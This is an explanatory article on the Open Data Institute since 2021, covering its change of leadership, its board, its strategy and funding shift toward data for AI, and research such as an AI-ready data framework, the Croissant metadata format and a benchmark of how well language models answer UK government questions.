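# The Open Data Institute since 2021: its leadership and its turn to data for AI

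## The institute and its change of leadership

The Open Data Institute is a non-profit company in London that does research, training, consultancy and policy work on how organisations collect, publish and share data. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence, founded it in 2012. It first focused on open data, meaning data that anyone may access, use and share. Its interests have since widened, and much of its recent work concerns the data that AI systems depend on. Jeni Tennison, who became chief executive in 2016, left in 2021. Louise Burke, who has worked there since its first year, now runs it, and both founders still sit on the board.

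The government played a large part in founding the institute. According to the Open Data Institute's profile *Sir Nigel Shadbolt*, the prime minister made Shadbolt and Berners-Lee advisers on public sector information in 2009, and their work led to data.gov.uk, the state's catalogue of datasets. The Chancellor announced the institute in the Autumn Statement of 2011, and the Technology Strategy Board, a public body that funded innovation, helped to develop it. The government announced the first two appointments in a September 2012 press release, *Open Data Institute appoints CEO*. Gavin Starks, founder of the environmental data firm AMEE, became chief executive. Tennison, then the technical architect of legislation.gov.uk, the official website of British law, became technical director.

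The Open Data Institute is a private company limited by guarantee. It has no shareholders, and its members promise a small sum towards its debts if it fails. It pays no dividends and reinvests any surplus from commercial work. It calls itself non-partisan and independent of government. Because it has no owners to answer to, its directors matter more than they would in an ordinary firm. Its *Governance statement* describes the company as "controlled by its Board".

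### The data spectrum

When Starks took over, people used the word "data" very loosely. In an essay on the site Dgen, he recalls ministers who spoke on stage of a revolution in "big, open, personal data", which conflated separate things and left some listeners worried about their own records. A first diagram failed to separate the categories clearly. It took hundreds of presentations before the institute arrived at the data spectrum, a scale from closed through shared to open that sorts data by whether someone can use it. That depends on the licence, not on the dataset's size or on whether the data is personal, commercial or governmental. The diagram is free to copy, and the Open Data Institute's *The Data Spectrum* (2020) offers it in nine languages besides English.

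A leisure centre could hold open, shared and closed data. Its swimming timetable is open data if the centre publishes it under a licence that lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. More than 6,000 organisations had published activity data this way by the end of 2023, through a standard that the institute runs with Sport England, according to the Open Data Institute's *Annual Review The ODI in 2023*. Attendance records are shared data if the centre gives them to university researchers under an agreement that limits their use. Its lifeguards' contracts, which stay in the office, are closed data. These categories follow the definitions in the Open Data Institute's *Understanding our rights to access data*.

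While Starks was at the institute, it gave examples of shared and closed data but did not address their problems, which it considered outside its remit. He has since proposed sharper definitions. Shared data would have a licence written in advance for particular uses and an open description of the dataset's contents and terms. Closed data would need a new contract each time. The middle of the scale is difficult because anything less than an open licence, which settles access once for everyone, requires someone to decide who gets access and for what.

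The institute had moved well into this territory before its leadership changed. In a year-end letter, Shadbolt (2020) reported that it had begun a programme that year on data institutions, organisations that look after data on behalf of others and decide who may use it and how. Two years later, in *Totting up a decade of ones and zeros at the ODI*, an article for Computer Weekly, Burke admitted that staff in the early years had believed, "perhaps unreasonably", that wide adoption of open data could bring about social, economic and environmental change. She still saw an enormous role for open data. The widening she described was already under way when Tennison was in charge, so it should not be credited to the change of leadership.

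### From Tennison to Burke

Starks left the board on 30 September 2016, according to Companies House, the British company register. Tennison became chief executive that year and a director the following April. In 2020 she moved from chief executive to vice president and chief strategy adviser, according to Creative Commons' *Jeni Tennison*, and her directorship ended on 1 October 2021. The register still lists her occupation as "Chief Executive", but its occupation entries can be out of date. Burke's was still "Chief Operating Officer" in April 2024, several years after that had stopped being correct.

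Burke comes from accountancy and finance. She joined in 2012 and served as chief finance officer and chief operating officer, according to the Open Data Institute's *Louise Burke*, and she has been a director since 1 December 2017. The institute's staff list, *ODI team*, showed her as managing director by 21 September 2021, while Tennison was still on the board as vice president. Burke joined the board of a trading subsidiary on 1 October, the day Tennison resigned, according to filings in Companies House's *Open Data Institute Trading Limited*.

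The board that the Open Data Institute listed in October 2021 had no chief executive. Burke was managing director when she wrote for Computer Weekly in April 2022, and she still had that title in the acknowledgements of the Open Data Institute's *The ODI five year strategy 2023–2028* (2023), dated February. The speakers' page of the Open Data Institute's *ODI Summit 2023* (2023) lists her as chief executive by the annual conference that November. The institute therefore brought back the old title between February and November 2023 and gave it to the person already doing the job. The job seems to have changed little. Under the older governance statement, the managing director sat on the board and led the senior managers, and Burke does both as chief executive. She is Tennison's only successor.

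Shadbolt's title also changed during this period. The Open Data Institute's *Mumsnet founder Justine Roberts and fintech expert Anna Mazzone join the ODI* gave it as "Chairman" in 2018, and he signed the 2020 letter as "Chairman and Co-Founder". By 21 September 2021 he was executive chair, a title that normally means the chair of the board also helps run the organisation. He may have taken on a larger role because the institute no longer had a chief executive, but only the timing supports this explanation.

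The executive chair's role is unclear, because neither the governance statement nor the shorter account of governance that the Open Data Institute gives today lists separate duties for the post. Both describe the board as a whole, which devises the strategy, raises funds, approves the budget and decides on large investments. According to the older statement, the board also hires the executive, and senior managers run the institute from day to day. In November 2026 the executive leadership team on the institute's website had four members: Burke, Stuart Coleman for learning and consultancy, Elena Simperl, who became director of research in 2023, and Kim Michael Sørensen for strategic initiatives. Shadbolt was not among them, although he is executive chair. He is also Principal of Jesus College, Oxford, so he is unlikely to work full time for the institute.

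Most likely, Burke manages the staff and their work, while Shadbolt speaks for the institute on data and AI and leads the board that sets her direction. Their roles overlap somewhat. Burke has a vote on the board, and they both signed the foreword to the 2023 review. A year earlier, Shadbolt introduced the tenth-anniversary review as executive chair on the institute's website (Open Data Institute, 2023).

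### Tennison and Connected by Data

Tennison has described her path away from the institute in *Empowering communities through data*, an essay for TPXimpact, a consultancy that works with the public sector. She mentions her departure only with the words "After I left" and gives no reason for it. At the institute she had championed open data and had also worked on how to share information ethically when it could not be open. That led her to a question about power: "who gets to make decisions about data?"

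Tennison launched Connected by Data, a non-profit campaign to give communities a say over data and AI, on 1 March 2022. In its founding essay, *Connected by data*, Tennison (2022) argued that decisions about data have to be collective because data is already processed collectively. When the consultancy Cambridge Analytica gathered data through a Facebook quiz, each person who completed it also exposed the data of friends and family. Strangers' taste in films shapes what Netflix recommends. Individuals can also find it hard to see harm, since a customer whose insurer charges too much sees only one price, and detecting the bias requires a comparison across many customers. Tennison also held that individual consent had failed because the processing is complex, people often have no real choice of service, and companies design the choices to get the result they want. She compared this to food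 safety, where people may decide for themselves whether to lick a bowl of raw cookie dough but rely on regulators to keep plastic out of their dinner.

According to the essay, the campaign needed a story as attractive as "you own your data", a slogan Tennison thought superficially empowering and a distraction. It also needed practical methods, from citizens' juries to surveys that a small firm could afford, and it needed law, since an organisation that convenes a jury is free to ignore the verdict. The legal part is the most important, because without it the other two produce only good advice, which a company can decline whenever following it would cost money.

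The institute did not drop this concern when Tennison left, and it opened a research programme on participatory data in 2023. Her campaign and the institute now back different remedies, most clearly over personal data stores, services in which each person keeps their own data and grants others access to it. In her essay, Tennison counted these among the projects that divert effort and money from collective decisions. The institute is now the steward of Solid, a technology Berners-Lee started for such stores, and its staff list for November 2026 includes three people who work mainly on it. It took on this role after Tennison left, so the role cannot explain her departure.

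The two organisations also differ greatly in size. The institute puts its running costs at about £7m. The grants listed on Connected by Data's *About us* page are in the low hundreds of thousands, including $275,000 from the Shuttleworth Foundation between the launch and February 2024 and $250,000 over 18 months from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor. Tennison planned from the start for the campaign to last only three to five years. At the end of the fourth, she wrote in a post on Connected by Data's *Jeni Tennison* page that it had at most one more to go. Its later projects include work with the Trades Union Congress and nine education unions, from July 2025 to April 2026, on how unions can understand and negotiate over AI.

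### The board since 2021

The October 2021 list had nine people: the two founders, Tennison, Burke, the company secretary Rob Bryan, and four non-executive directors. The non-executives were Roger Hampson, a former local authority chief executive; Martin Tisné of the Omidyar Network; Justine Roberts, who founded the parents' website Mumsnet; and Anna Mazzone, a specialist in financial technology and risk. Tisné left on 31 March 2022, though Companies House received the notice only in April 2023. The institute still listed Roberts and Mazzone as board members in February 2025. Both stepped down on 30 September that year, according to filings that the business data firm Endole reproduces.

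That left five directors on the board, Berners-Lee, Shadbolt, Bryan, Hampson and Burke. The first four had been directors since 2012, the institute's founding year, and Burke had joined the staff that same year. By June 2026 the Open Data Institute had announced a sixth director, Jacky Wright, a former senior partner and chief technology and platform officer at the consultancy McKinsey. Wright appears to be the first director from outside the institute since Roberts and Mazzone arrived in March 2018.

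The two announcements, eight years apart, describe the mission in almost the same words, as helping companies and governments build "an open, trustworthy data ecosystem". In 2018 Roberts spoke of privacy, influence and democracy, Mazzone spoke of information standards and regulation, and nobody mentioned AI. In 2026 Wright began with "the era of AI", and Shadbolt linked AI's prospects to how good its underlying data is and how well people look after it. Welcoming statements prove little about what the staff do, but these suggest that the same chair now sees AI as a new reason to pursue the mission.

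Such long service has clear benefits for the institute, though whether it is good overall is a matter of judgement. Berners-Lee and Shadbolt had advised the government on data for about three years before the institute opened, and few organisations of its size have a founder so well known to ministers. The institute links its research standing to its "respected academic founders". Shadbolt's field is AI, which must have made the turn towards data for AI easier to lead and explain. Burke has inside knowledge of the institute's finances.

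The drawback, if there is one, is probably weaker challenge from within the board. The older governance statement provides for six non-executive directors, who fill two committees. There are now only three non-executives and three committees, for ethics, for audit and risk, and for pay, nominations and governance. Bryan is also company secretary and set up the institute's legal structure, and Hampson wrote a book with Shadbolt. Neither fact makes a person a poor critic, and people who have known a chair for fourteen years may well speak more bluntly than a newcomer would. Still, Wright is the only director who did not help to build the institute, and only one such director is few for a board that has just moved its work towards a crowded and fast-changing field. The institute has replaced its chief executive twice but has never had to replace a founder. Both founders are now in their seventies,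 and finding a chair who can do without a founder's authority looks harder than either search for a chief executive.

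## How the strategy and funding moved towards AI

In February 2023 the institute published the strategy it still works under, which covers the five years to 2028. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. AI takes up little of the strategy's sixty-odd pages, and most of the institute's turn towards AI came later.

### The strategy for 2023 to 2028

Most of the pressures that the Open Data Institute set out to answer had little to do with new technology. It listed climate change, war, ageing populations and inequality first, then low trust between countries and in the organisations that hold data. It was also concerned about skills, and cited a survey in which only 21% of workers worldwide felt fully confident with data. Its remedy for nearly all of these was better data infrastructure, meaning the datasets, standards, technology, rules and organisations that make data usable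 by others. It quoted an estimate, produced for it by the consultancy Frontier Economics, that more data sharing could be worth between $700bn and $1.75tn across the twenty largest economies. Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, comes last in the summary's list of pressures.

The strategy then sets out six principles. In plain words, they are:

1. Strong data infrastructure is the basis for data that people can trust and use, and it can help with the world's most pressing problems.
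2. That infrastructure includes closed, shared and open data, but open data is the best foundation.
3. Data has to cross borders between countries and between organisations, which takes trust in the data and in whoever shares it.
4. People need independent organisations to help them benefit from data.
5. Anyone who collects or uses data should watch for bias, inequality and imbalances of power.
6. The world needs more leaders who understand data.

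None of them mentions AI. The principle about independent organisations is also, fairly openly, a case for funding the institute.

The strategy lists 20 priorities and 23 commitments under its principles. The priorities include work on trusted data sharing in climate and energy, health, and financial services. The three commitments on leadership and skills repeat the three priorities on that subject almost word for word. Only one commitment concerns AI. In it, the institute promised to work with developers of AI systems so that their training data suits its purpose, and to demonstrate that good open data is a foundation for this. This commitment falls under the principle on open data, and the strategy's conclusion does not mention AI.

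The institute acknowledged that in its first decade it had overestimated how well organisations, especially private companies, managed their data, and had failed to win open address data for Britain. When the government sold Royal Mail in 2013, it included the Postcode Address File, the authoritative list of the country's postal addresses. Ten years of campaigning had not made the file open.

### When the AI passages went in

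The institute said in the strategy's business model pages that it was writing in late 2022. But the strategy also mentions Google Bard, a chatbot that Google announced on 6 February 2023, so the institute must have added at least that sentence in the month of publication. The footer on each page, "V1.1 2023-02", also suggests a revised version.

There are other signs of late editing. The page on bias covers deep fakes and skewed datasets but does not mention generative AI. The summary of the same material, a few pages later, adds a sentence on generative AI and the urgent need for suitable training data. None of the strategy's hundred or so endnotes supports the sentences that name generative AI.

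The earlier draft probably covered AI too, but less prominently. One passage cites a 2020 source for the forecast that AI and automation will add 14% to world output by 2030. The same section covers Web3, a proposed web without central platforms, and digital twins, which are live computer models of real things such as roads or pipes. Staff most likely drafted the strategy with AI as one technology among several, then added generative AI shortly before publication. That would help to explain why the principles don't mention AI, although they don't mention Web3 either, and a principle about data infrastructure need not name every technology that uses data.

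### From one commitment to the mission

The emphasis changed within the year, and the theme of the annual summit in November 2023 was "Without data, there is no AI". In its review of that year, the Open Data Institute explained that it feared people would look only at the "bright shiny" technology and forget the data, so the slogan was partly a defence of the institute's old subject. That autumn it was also a founding partner of the AI Fringe, a series of events around the UK government's AI Safety Summit. It organised three panels there, on data literacy, open data and data assurance (showing others that they can trust an organisation's data and how it handles it), all subjects it had worked on before ChatGPT existed.

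The review's foreword begins with generative AI, but most of the projects described after it are about other subjects, including fuel poverty, workers' rights and the climate. One of the five research programmes the institute began in 2023 was about AI.

In March 2024, with a general election approaching, the institute launched its *ODI Policy Manifesto* (2024), aimed at all parties. Its introduction gives AI a prominent place, but many of its requests are older causes. The institute wanted public data to be open by default, with published reasons for any exception, and asked again for the Postcode Address File to be made open. It called for more Smart Data schemes, which let customers share their data securely with another company, as Open Banking does with bank accounts. On AI, it wanted regulators' powers to have a basis in statute and the government to add a principle about data to its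 five principles for AI regulation. It also asked for AI-ready data, which is data whose content, description and means of access let an AI system find it and use it correctly for a given purpose.

AI did not dominate the manifesto's launch either. Computer Weekly's *Open Data Institute launches digital policy manifesto* quotes the institute's Resham Kotecha, who said that people feared for their own medical records after hospital staff had looked at the Princess of Wales's.

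By July the institute was putting AI first. Within three weeks of Labour's election win, it had published a white paper called *Building a better future with data and AI*. According to MadTech's *Fundamental issues* (2024), the paper drew on research from the first half of the year and warned that weaknesses in Britain's technical infrastructure threatened the gains people expected from AI. The institute made five requests of the new government, including wide access to good public and private data so that more companies could compete in AI. IoT Insider's *Lack of quality data threatens AI boom, says ODI* also lists more power for individuals and the enforcement of data protection and labour rights in the data supply chain, which includes the people who label data for AI companies. FutureScot covered the requests as a "five-point AI plan" in *Open Data Institute calls on new government to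 adopt five-point AI plan*. The March manifesto had already included most of this, covering access, rights and public participation, but in July the institute presented them as conditions for good AI.

The institute updated the manifesto in September. *The ODI's updated policy recommendations* tied the institute's requests to the new government's planned bills and kept the six principles as headings. EWADA (2024), an Oxford research project that Shadbolt leads, reported that its team had contributed to both the updated manifesto and the five-year strategy. It also linked the need for trustworthy data to the spread of AI in health care and education.

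The institute also changed its name for the manifesto. Its *Impact Dashboard 2024* (2024) calls it a "data manifesto", but *An ODI European data and AI policy manifesto*, a later version for the European Union, describes the British original as a manifesto for "data and AI policy". The European version has the same six principles, but the institute now presented them as the basis for a distinctly European way of developing AI.

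The Open Data Institute's *The ODI in 2025* says that its mission, vision and six principles "remained constant" while AI advanced. This is true of the principles, which appear on its website today in nearly the same words as in 2023, but less clearly true of the mission. In the 2023 strategy and the 2023 review, the mission was to create an open, trustworthy data ecosystem. The institute now describes it as an ecosystem "on which AI systems and other technologies can depend". Almost the same phrase was in the introduction to the 2023 strategy, where it may have been a late insertion.

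The web page is undated. If the wording changed after the end of 2025, the institute's claim was true of the year it described. In September 2026 the institute joined the Digital Public Goods Alliance, an international body that promotes open technology. The institute's profile there, *Open Data Institute*, does not use the new wording. It gives the mission as ensuring that data works for everyone and does not mention AI.

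In 2026, the institute reviewed the first three years of the strategy. In *State of the Data Nation*, it accepts that its work has "changed emphasis" but maintains that its principles have not changed. It is adapting its priorities and commitments for the years to 2028, and will work on the foundations that make data reliable, particularly data that goes into AI systems. The single AI commitment of 2023 has in effect become the main theme.

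The institute has had mixed results with other commitments. It has produced the yearly progress reviews it promised. It promised to keep open data as its core purpose, and the 2024 manifesto still gave open data its own chapter. It also promised a sustainable business model, which it called a condition for everything else, but by the end of 2024 that promise was in trouble.

### Income and funders

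The institute started with a public core grant of £10m over five years, paid through the Technology Strategy Board, but has had to find more and more of its income elsewhere. Over its first decade it raised £33m from companies and philanthropic funders, alongside £22m of government investment. By its own account, by late 2022 government provided 15 to 20% of its funding, and philanthropic and other grant-giving bodies provided 20 to 30%. The rest came from private contracts and other kinds of grant.

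Besides grants, the Open Data Institute gets income from consultancy, research, training, partnerships and membership fees. It has more than 600 member organisations. In its strategy, it planned membership tiers with different access to its content, and it relaunched the membership scheme at the end of 2023. Tiered access fits slightly awkwardly with its founding commitment to openness, though the institute also promised to keep offering free reports and tools.

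Over five years, the institute's programme on data institutions brought in more than £3.5m and left £1m after direct costs. The institute used part of that money to look for subjects to work on next.

The last two years of published figures are poor. Endole's *Open Data Institute* gives the financial position at the end of 2024 and the change over the year, so the 2023 figures can be calculated from it.

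| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | £5.63m | £4.12m |
| Employees | 55 | 43 |
| Cash in bank | £1.03m | £0.04m |
| Total assets | £3.09m | £3.12m |
| Total liabilities | £2.63m | £3.22m |
| Net assets | £0.46m | −£0.09m |

The institute lost more than a quarter of its turnover and more than a fifth of its staff in one year, and ended it with slightly more liabilities than assets. The fall in cash was less serious than it looks, because total assets hardly changed. Other assets replaced the cash, perhaps money that clients and funders still owed. Some of the liabilities may be grants the institute had received but not yet spent, which is common in organisations like this. Still, it held only £39,000 in cash, which is very little for an employer of 43 people.

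These figures are hard to reconcile with the £7m the institute gives as its running costs. Either the £7m comes from a year when it spent more, or the turnover leaves out some grants. Companies House registered the 2021 accounts in January 2023 and the 2022 accounts in January 2024, both more than three months after the usual deadline. For 2022 the institute also switched from full accounts to small-company accounts, which can give less detail.

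According to the 2023 review, Omidyar Network gave an unrestricted $250,000 to help carry out the strategy. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American funder, gave $250,000 that December for core activities and for data-centric AI, which improves AI systems through the data they use and not only through their models. The sports data project received a £985,000 extension, more than twice the two grants combined. Microsoft was in the third year of a partnership on open data and the climate.

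Omidyar supported the Open Data Institute before its turn to AI. The institute's *News* has an undated headline about $2.5m from Omidyar, beside a picture of Tennison, which suggests the money came while she was there.

### Whether money explains the change

There is some evidence that funding influenced the institute's move towards AI. The institute credited its partnerships with Omidyar and McGovern for several of its new research programmes, including the one on AI. In its March 2024 manifesto, it complained that independent organisations like itself were "being defunded". It then pointed to an American initiative in which philanthropic bodies had put more than $200m into AI in the public interest, and asked the British government to consider something similar. That year it also set a target of one international philanthropic partnership and formed internal groups to approach funders such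 as Rockefeller and Mastercard.

The institute also had a commercial reason to sharpen its message. In its strategy, it said its biggest challenge was standing out from rivals, because consultancies had built whole departments around work that few people had discussed ten years earlier. The claim that AI depends on good data gave it something distinctive to say when AI was attracting wide attention.

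But the order of events suggests that money did not start the turn to AI. The AI passages were in the strategy by February 2023, ten months before the McGovern grant, and the largest award named for that year was unrelated to AI. If the institute turned to AI for the income, the turn had not paid off by the end of 2024, since turnover fell by £1.5m in the year that AI moved to the front of its policy work. That does not rule out income as a motive, and falling income may have made AI funders more attractive. Money most likely strengthened a change that ChatGPT had started and that the executive chair, whose own field is AI, had good reason to welcome.

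### Sport and water

The institute says that its principles stayed the same and only its emphasis changed. Another reading is that AI has become the purpose around which it organises everything else. A good way to choose between these readings is to look for work that would make just as much sense without AI.

OpenActive, the standard behind the leisure centres' open timetables, is the clearest case. Sport England first tried to build a single national activity finder, Spogo, but concluded that one product would not suit everyone. The institute instead wrote a common data format that anyone can use to build a finder. It also trained providers, supported start-ups that used the data and added online classes to the standard during the pandemic.

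An outside assessment in 2019 estimated that the standards could prevent up to 110 early deaths a year and add up to £20m a year in productivity. Those are upper limits, and nobody has measured such effects. There is more solid evidence from one leisure operator, Everyone Active, which gained almost 11,500 customers through a company that combined its data with other providers'. Of those customers, 36% had never used Everyone Active's services before. The 18-month extension agreed in late 2023 was meant to make OpenActive able to last without this kind of support. The institute thus kept the project going well into its AI years, while looking for a way to stop depending on one grant.

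The water industry has a different problem, public distrust. The institute worked with Ofwat, the regulator, and all the large water companies to make more of their data open. It helped to design Stream, the industry's first open data platform, which publishes figures on company performance and drinking water quality. With the institute's support, United Utilities, Northumbrian Water and Welsh Water have publicly committed to open data. People who want to know what is in their tap water benefit from this even if no AI system uses the figures.

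This work has continued. The 21 newest titles in the Open Data Institute's *Reports* in 2026 include an open data strategy for the water industry, a study of data licences for energy networks and two reports on health. But eleven of the 21 have AI or language models in the title, including two on the National Data Library, the government's plan to make public sector data easier to find and use. Titles are a crude measure, but about half is a large share for a subject that accounted for one of 23 commitments three years earlier.

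The institute's own account is accurate about its principles and its work with particular industries. But it understates the change in research and policy, where AI is now the usual reason for the work and often its subject. Calling AI the purpose of the whole organisation would go too far, because water companies and leisure centres still come to it for help with open data. The move away from open data may be more telling than the move towards AI. Of those 21 reports, only the one on water has "open data" in its title.

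## Research under Elena Simperl

Elena Simperl has directed the institute's research since 2023. She is a professor of computer science at King's College London and co-directs its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the college's *Professor Elena Simperl*. She is also president of the Semantic Web Science Association, whose members work to make web content meaningful to machines. Much of what the Open Data Institute now recommends to governments, above all machine-readable descriptions of datasets, is close to her academic speciality.

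The institute restructured its research the year Simperl arrived and made Gefion Thuermer head of research. It also began five programmes, listed in its 2023 review, that followed from that year's strategy. They covered the digital divide, global data infrastructure, data-centric AI, participatory data (which gives people a say over data about them) and privacy-enhancing technologies (which let analysts use data without exposing individuals).

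In 2024 Simperl also joined the AI advisory board of OpenUK, an industry body for open technology. In King's College London's *King's scientist joins prestigious AI Advisory Group* (2024), she said that more AI models were being released under open licences, but that AI was still far from having a genuinely open public infrastructure. Under her direction, the institute's researchers have defined good data for AI, helped to write a technical standard, and assessed the quality of British government data.

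### The framework for AI-ready data

The institute published the first version of its framework in spring 2025, and *An actionable framework for AI-ready data* (Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind it. Publishers of research data already had the FAIR principles, which say that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. But AI developers generally thought these principles set goals without giving the steps to reach them. The researchers reviewed earlier frameworks, interviewed five specialists and wrote 13 criteria in three categories.

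First, the dataset itself should follow recognised standards, such as those for dates or medical terms, and use words consistently, because software may treat "USA" and "United States" as two countries. Any imbalance, such as a shortage of rural households in a survey, should be easy to spot. The publisher should remove or protect personal details and choose a file format that machine-learning software can process.

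Metadata, the second category, should be readable by software and stay attached to the data. It should cover the dataset's size, structure and known flaws, where the data came from and how it has changed, and what the licence allows.

The surrounding infrastructure should include a website where people can find and preview the data, an API through which software can request it, and a record of every version.

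In December 2025 the institute added governance to its framework as a fourth category. The four governance criteria are rules written as code, named roles, a public contact and a clear process for getting access. The institute had debated whether the framework should define responsible use of data, and settled on technical requirements because people disagree about what responsible governance means. This makes the checklist easier to follow, but it leaves out the question of who gets to decide about data, which had troubled Tennison, so a publisher could meet all four criteria without consulting anyone the data describes.

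Majithia and colleagues applied the original 13 criteria to three well-known datasets. ERA5, a record of the world's weather since 1940 that several companies have used to train forecasting models, met all 12 that applied to it. They also judged the entry for human insulin in the Protein Data Bank to be AI-ready, but not Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images from the web. The image collection fully met eight criteria and the insulin entry only seven, so the verdict depends on a judgement about which failures matter most. The image collection failed outright on privacy and attached metadata, while the insulin entry partly met five criteria and failed none.

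The Open Data Institute (2025) also applied the framework to ten open datasets from around the world. Several had no API, and few had full version control. The API for the NHS's English prescribing data handled 6.3 million requests in 2023, compared with 300,000 manual downloads. One program can make thousands of requests in a day, so these figures exaggerate the API's share of use, but much of the data's use is clearly through software.

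### One spreadsheet, four categories

English councils report their spending to central government every year, and the government publishes the results as spreadsheets. *Insights from UK councils on standards, readiness and reform* (Simperl, Majithia and colleagues, 2025) assessed this series. The figures are complete because every council has to submit them, and they all follow the same accounting standards. Readers can rely on the figures if they read the accompanying notes.

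An official might ask an AI assistant how much Ealing spent on adult social care last year, and whether that was more than the year before. The series includes both budgets and actual spending, and separate technical notes define each category. An assistant that opens only the spreadsheet could give a plausible but wrong answer. It could report the budget as the spending, or count a service under social care that belongs in another category. If the government had corrected one year's figures, the assistant could compare a corrected number with an uncorrected one and report a rise that never happened.

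The dataset itself needs little work. The researchers recommend Parquet, which stores each column's values together so that software can read only the columns it needs. In *Governments as data providers for AI*, Majithia ranks it above CSV, a plain-text table format, and Excel last. Switching to Parquet would probably bring little gain for a table about a few hundred councils.

Better metadata would help most. An attached file could label budgets and actual spending, define each service and state the licence. Better infrastructure would let the assistant request one council's spending on one service, and a machine-readable list of changes would alert it to the correction. The governance criteria would also give the official someone to ask when the answer looked odd. Simperl and colleagues concluded that the information in datasets like this is sound but often needs better delivery.

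### Croissant

A publisher could write that attached file in Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets. Simperl co-chairs its working group at MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. *Croissant* (Akhtar et al., 2024) describes four layers built on Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines. The first layer records the dataset's name, description and version, and the second its source files. The third describes how the contents form records, such as a photograph and its row of details. The fourth explains what the contents mean for machine learning, such as which examples are for training and which are for testing.

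Croissant leaves data such as images and text unaltered in its original format, as Jain and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*. Common machine-learning tools can still load the data directly.

The institute co-wrote version 1.1 of Croissant, which adds a traceable history of the data, as well as terms of use that software can check, such as a ban on commercial use. It also helped build Croissant into CKAN, the software behind many open data portals, so that a portal can generate the dataset descriptions automatically.

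According to the Open Data Institute, more than 800,000 datasets have Croissant metadata on Hugging Face alone, a site where developers share models and data. This figure overstates how much publishers have changed their habits, because Hugging Face creates a basic record for them. Re-LAION-2B has such a record, but its metadata was still poor enough to count against it. Only one of the ten open datasets the institute reviewed, a text collection called CommonCorpus, used Croissant. The format gives publishers a place to record a dataset's flaws, but someone still has to find and describe them.

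### What models learned from government data

AI companies rarely disclose what they train their models on. In late 2024, Majithia and Simperl tried to infer from models' behaviour whether their training data included British government data. Their paper, *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, used small models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

They first made five models forget about 20 government web pages, mostly on benefits. Training normally adjusts a model to predict a text better. For 1,000 steps, the researchers instead adjusted the models to predict these pages worse, while keeping their predictions of a Wikipedia article on English constitutional law roughly steady. Before and after, they asked each model 18 questions about the pages and one control question about American welfare. Majithia marked all 190 answers by hand.

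Factual errors rose by 42.6% on average, while the models' writing remained about as fluent as before. Answers about mental health support for veterans barely worsened, but those about how Universal Credit interacts with Child Benefit became much worse. In general, errors rose most on questions that few of the first ten non-government Google results could answer.

Making a model forget a page may also erase facts it learned elsewhere, so the result can differ from never having shown it the page. In the Google results, facts with many other sources mostly survived, which is some reassurance. But one control question and one marker offer little protection against error.

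The researchers then checked whether models could recall figures from five datasets on data.gov.uk, such as the share of English households with a working smoke alarm. In 195 attempts the models recalled almost nothing, and the researchers concluded that data.gov.uk "is not a data provider for AI". That conclusion is too strong, because small models may just be bad at remembering numbers. The Gemma and Qwen models also failed to recall the Bank of England's interest rate, which newspapers print constantly. Newer versions of all three model families have since replaced the ones tested, and an assistant that can search the web does not need to remember the figures.

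### CitizenQuery-UK

In February 2026 the institute and researchers from NASA and American universities published a much larger test in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the government's main website, and had a Qwen model use them to write 22,066 questions and expected answers. Each question had an imagined asker of a certain age, region and education. To make the questions sound natural, the researchers imitated the phrasing of people on forums such as Reddit.

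Seven models answered 7,355 of the questions, and four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500. Another model, acting as judge, split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the facts in the expected answer. The score combines two proportions:

- Precision is the share of the claims that the expected answer supports.
- Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, up to a maximum of 1.

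The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. If the expected answer has eight facts and a model makes ten claims, six of them supported, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and the score is about 0.67.

These are the results for six of the eleven models when the prompt included no sample answers. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims in an answer minus the average number of facts in the expected answer.

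| Model | Mean score | Median score | Extra claims | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 8.4 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

ChatGPT 5.2 had the best median of these six but only the fifth-best mean, because some of its answers scored very badly. This is awkward for a public service because users cannot tell good answers from bad ones. The models also almost never declined questions they could not answer. The refusal-detection software wrongly flagged about one good answer in 150, so most of the percentages in the last column could be false positives. When the researchers added three sample answers to the prompt, six of the eleven models scored lower, including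 some whose answers had become more concise.

The main weakness is the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that both split the answers into claims and checked them. It was also one of the models tested, and came third, ahead of the much newer ChatGPT 5.2. It may have been lenient. A score of 0.92 is possible only if the judge finds support for at least 86% of the claims. The expected answers average about 500 characters, and Claude made some 17 more claims than they had facts, so it is hard to see how they could support nearly all of its claims. The researchers checked samples by hand and found only minor disagreements with the judge, which leaves this discrepancy unexplained.

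The scores are now useful mainly as a baseline, because newer models have replaced Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, ChatGPT 5.2 and Kimi K2, and the expected answers go out of date whenever the government changes a rule. The method should stay useful longer, because the institute and its partners released software that can build a similar test from another government's website.

### A small National Data Library

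Many AI systems now work as agents that look for data themselves, so it matters whether they can find and use it. In March 2026 the institute released NDL-Lite, a working prototype of the planned National Data Library, as Horton (2026) reported in *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI*. The institute had already sketched a design for the library in *How an AI-ready National Data Library would help UK science*, with dashboards to rate how ready each dataset was for AI.

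The team collected more than 100,000 files, 38GB in all, from six public sources and put them into a common structure. In *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, Simperl describes an agent that combined official data on electric vehicle chargers with transcripts of parliamentary debates. In under a minute, the agent wrote a short report on business opportunities in rural charging.

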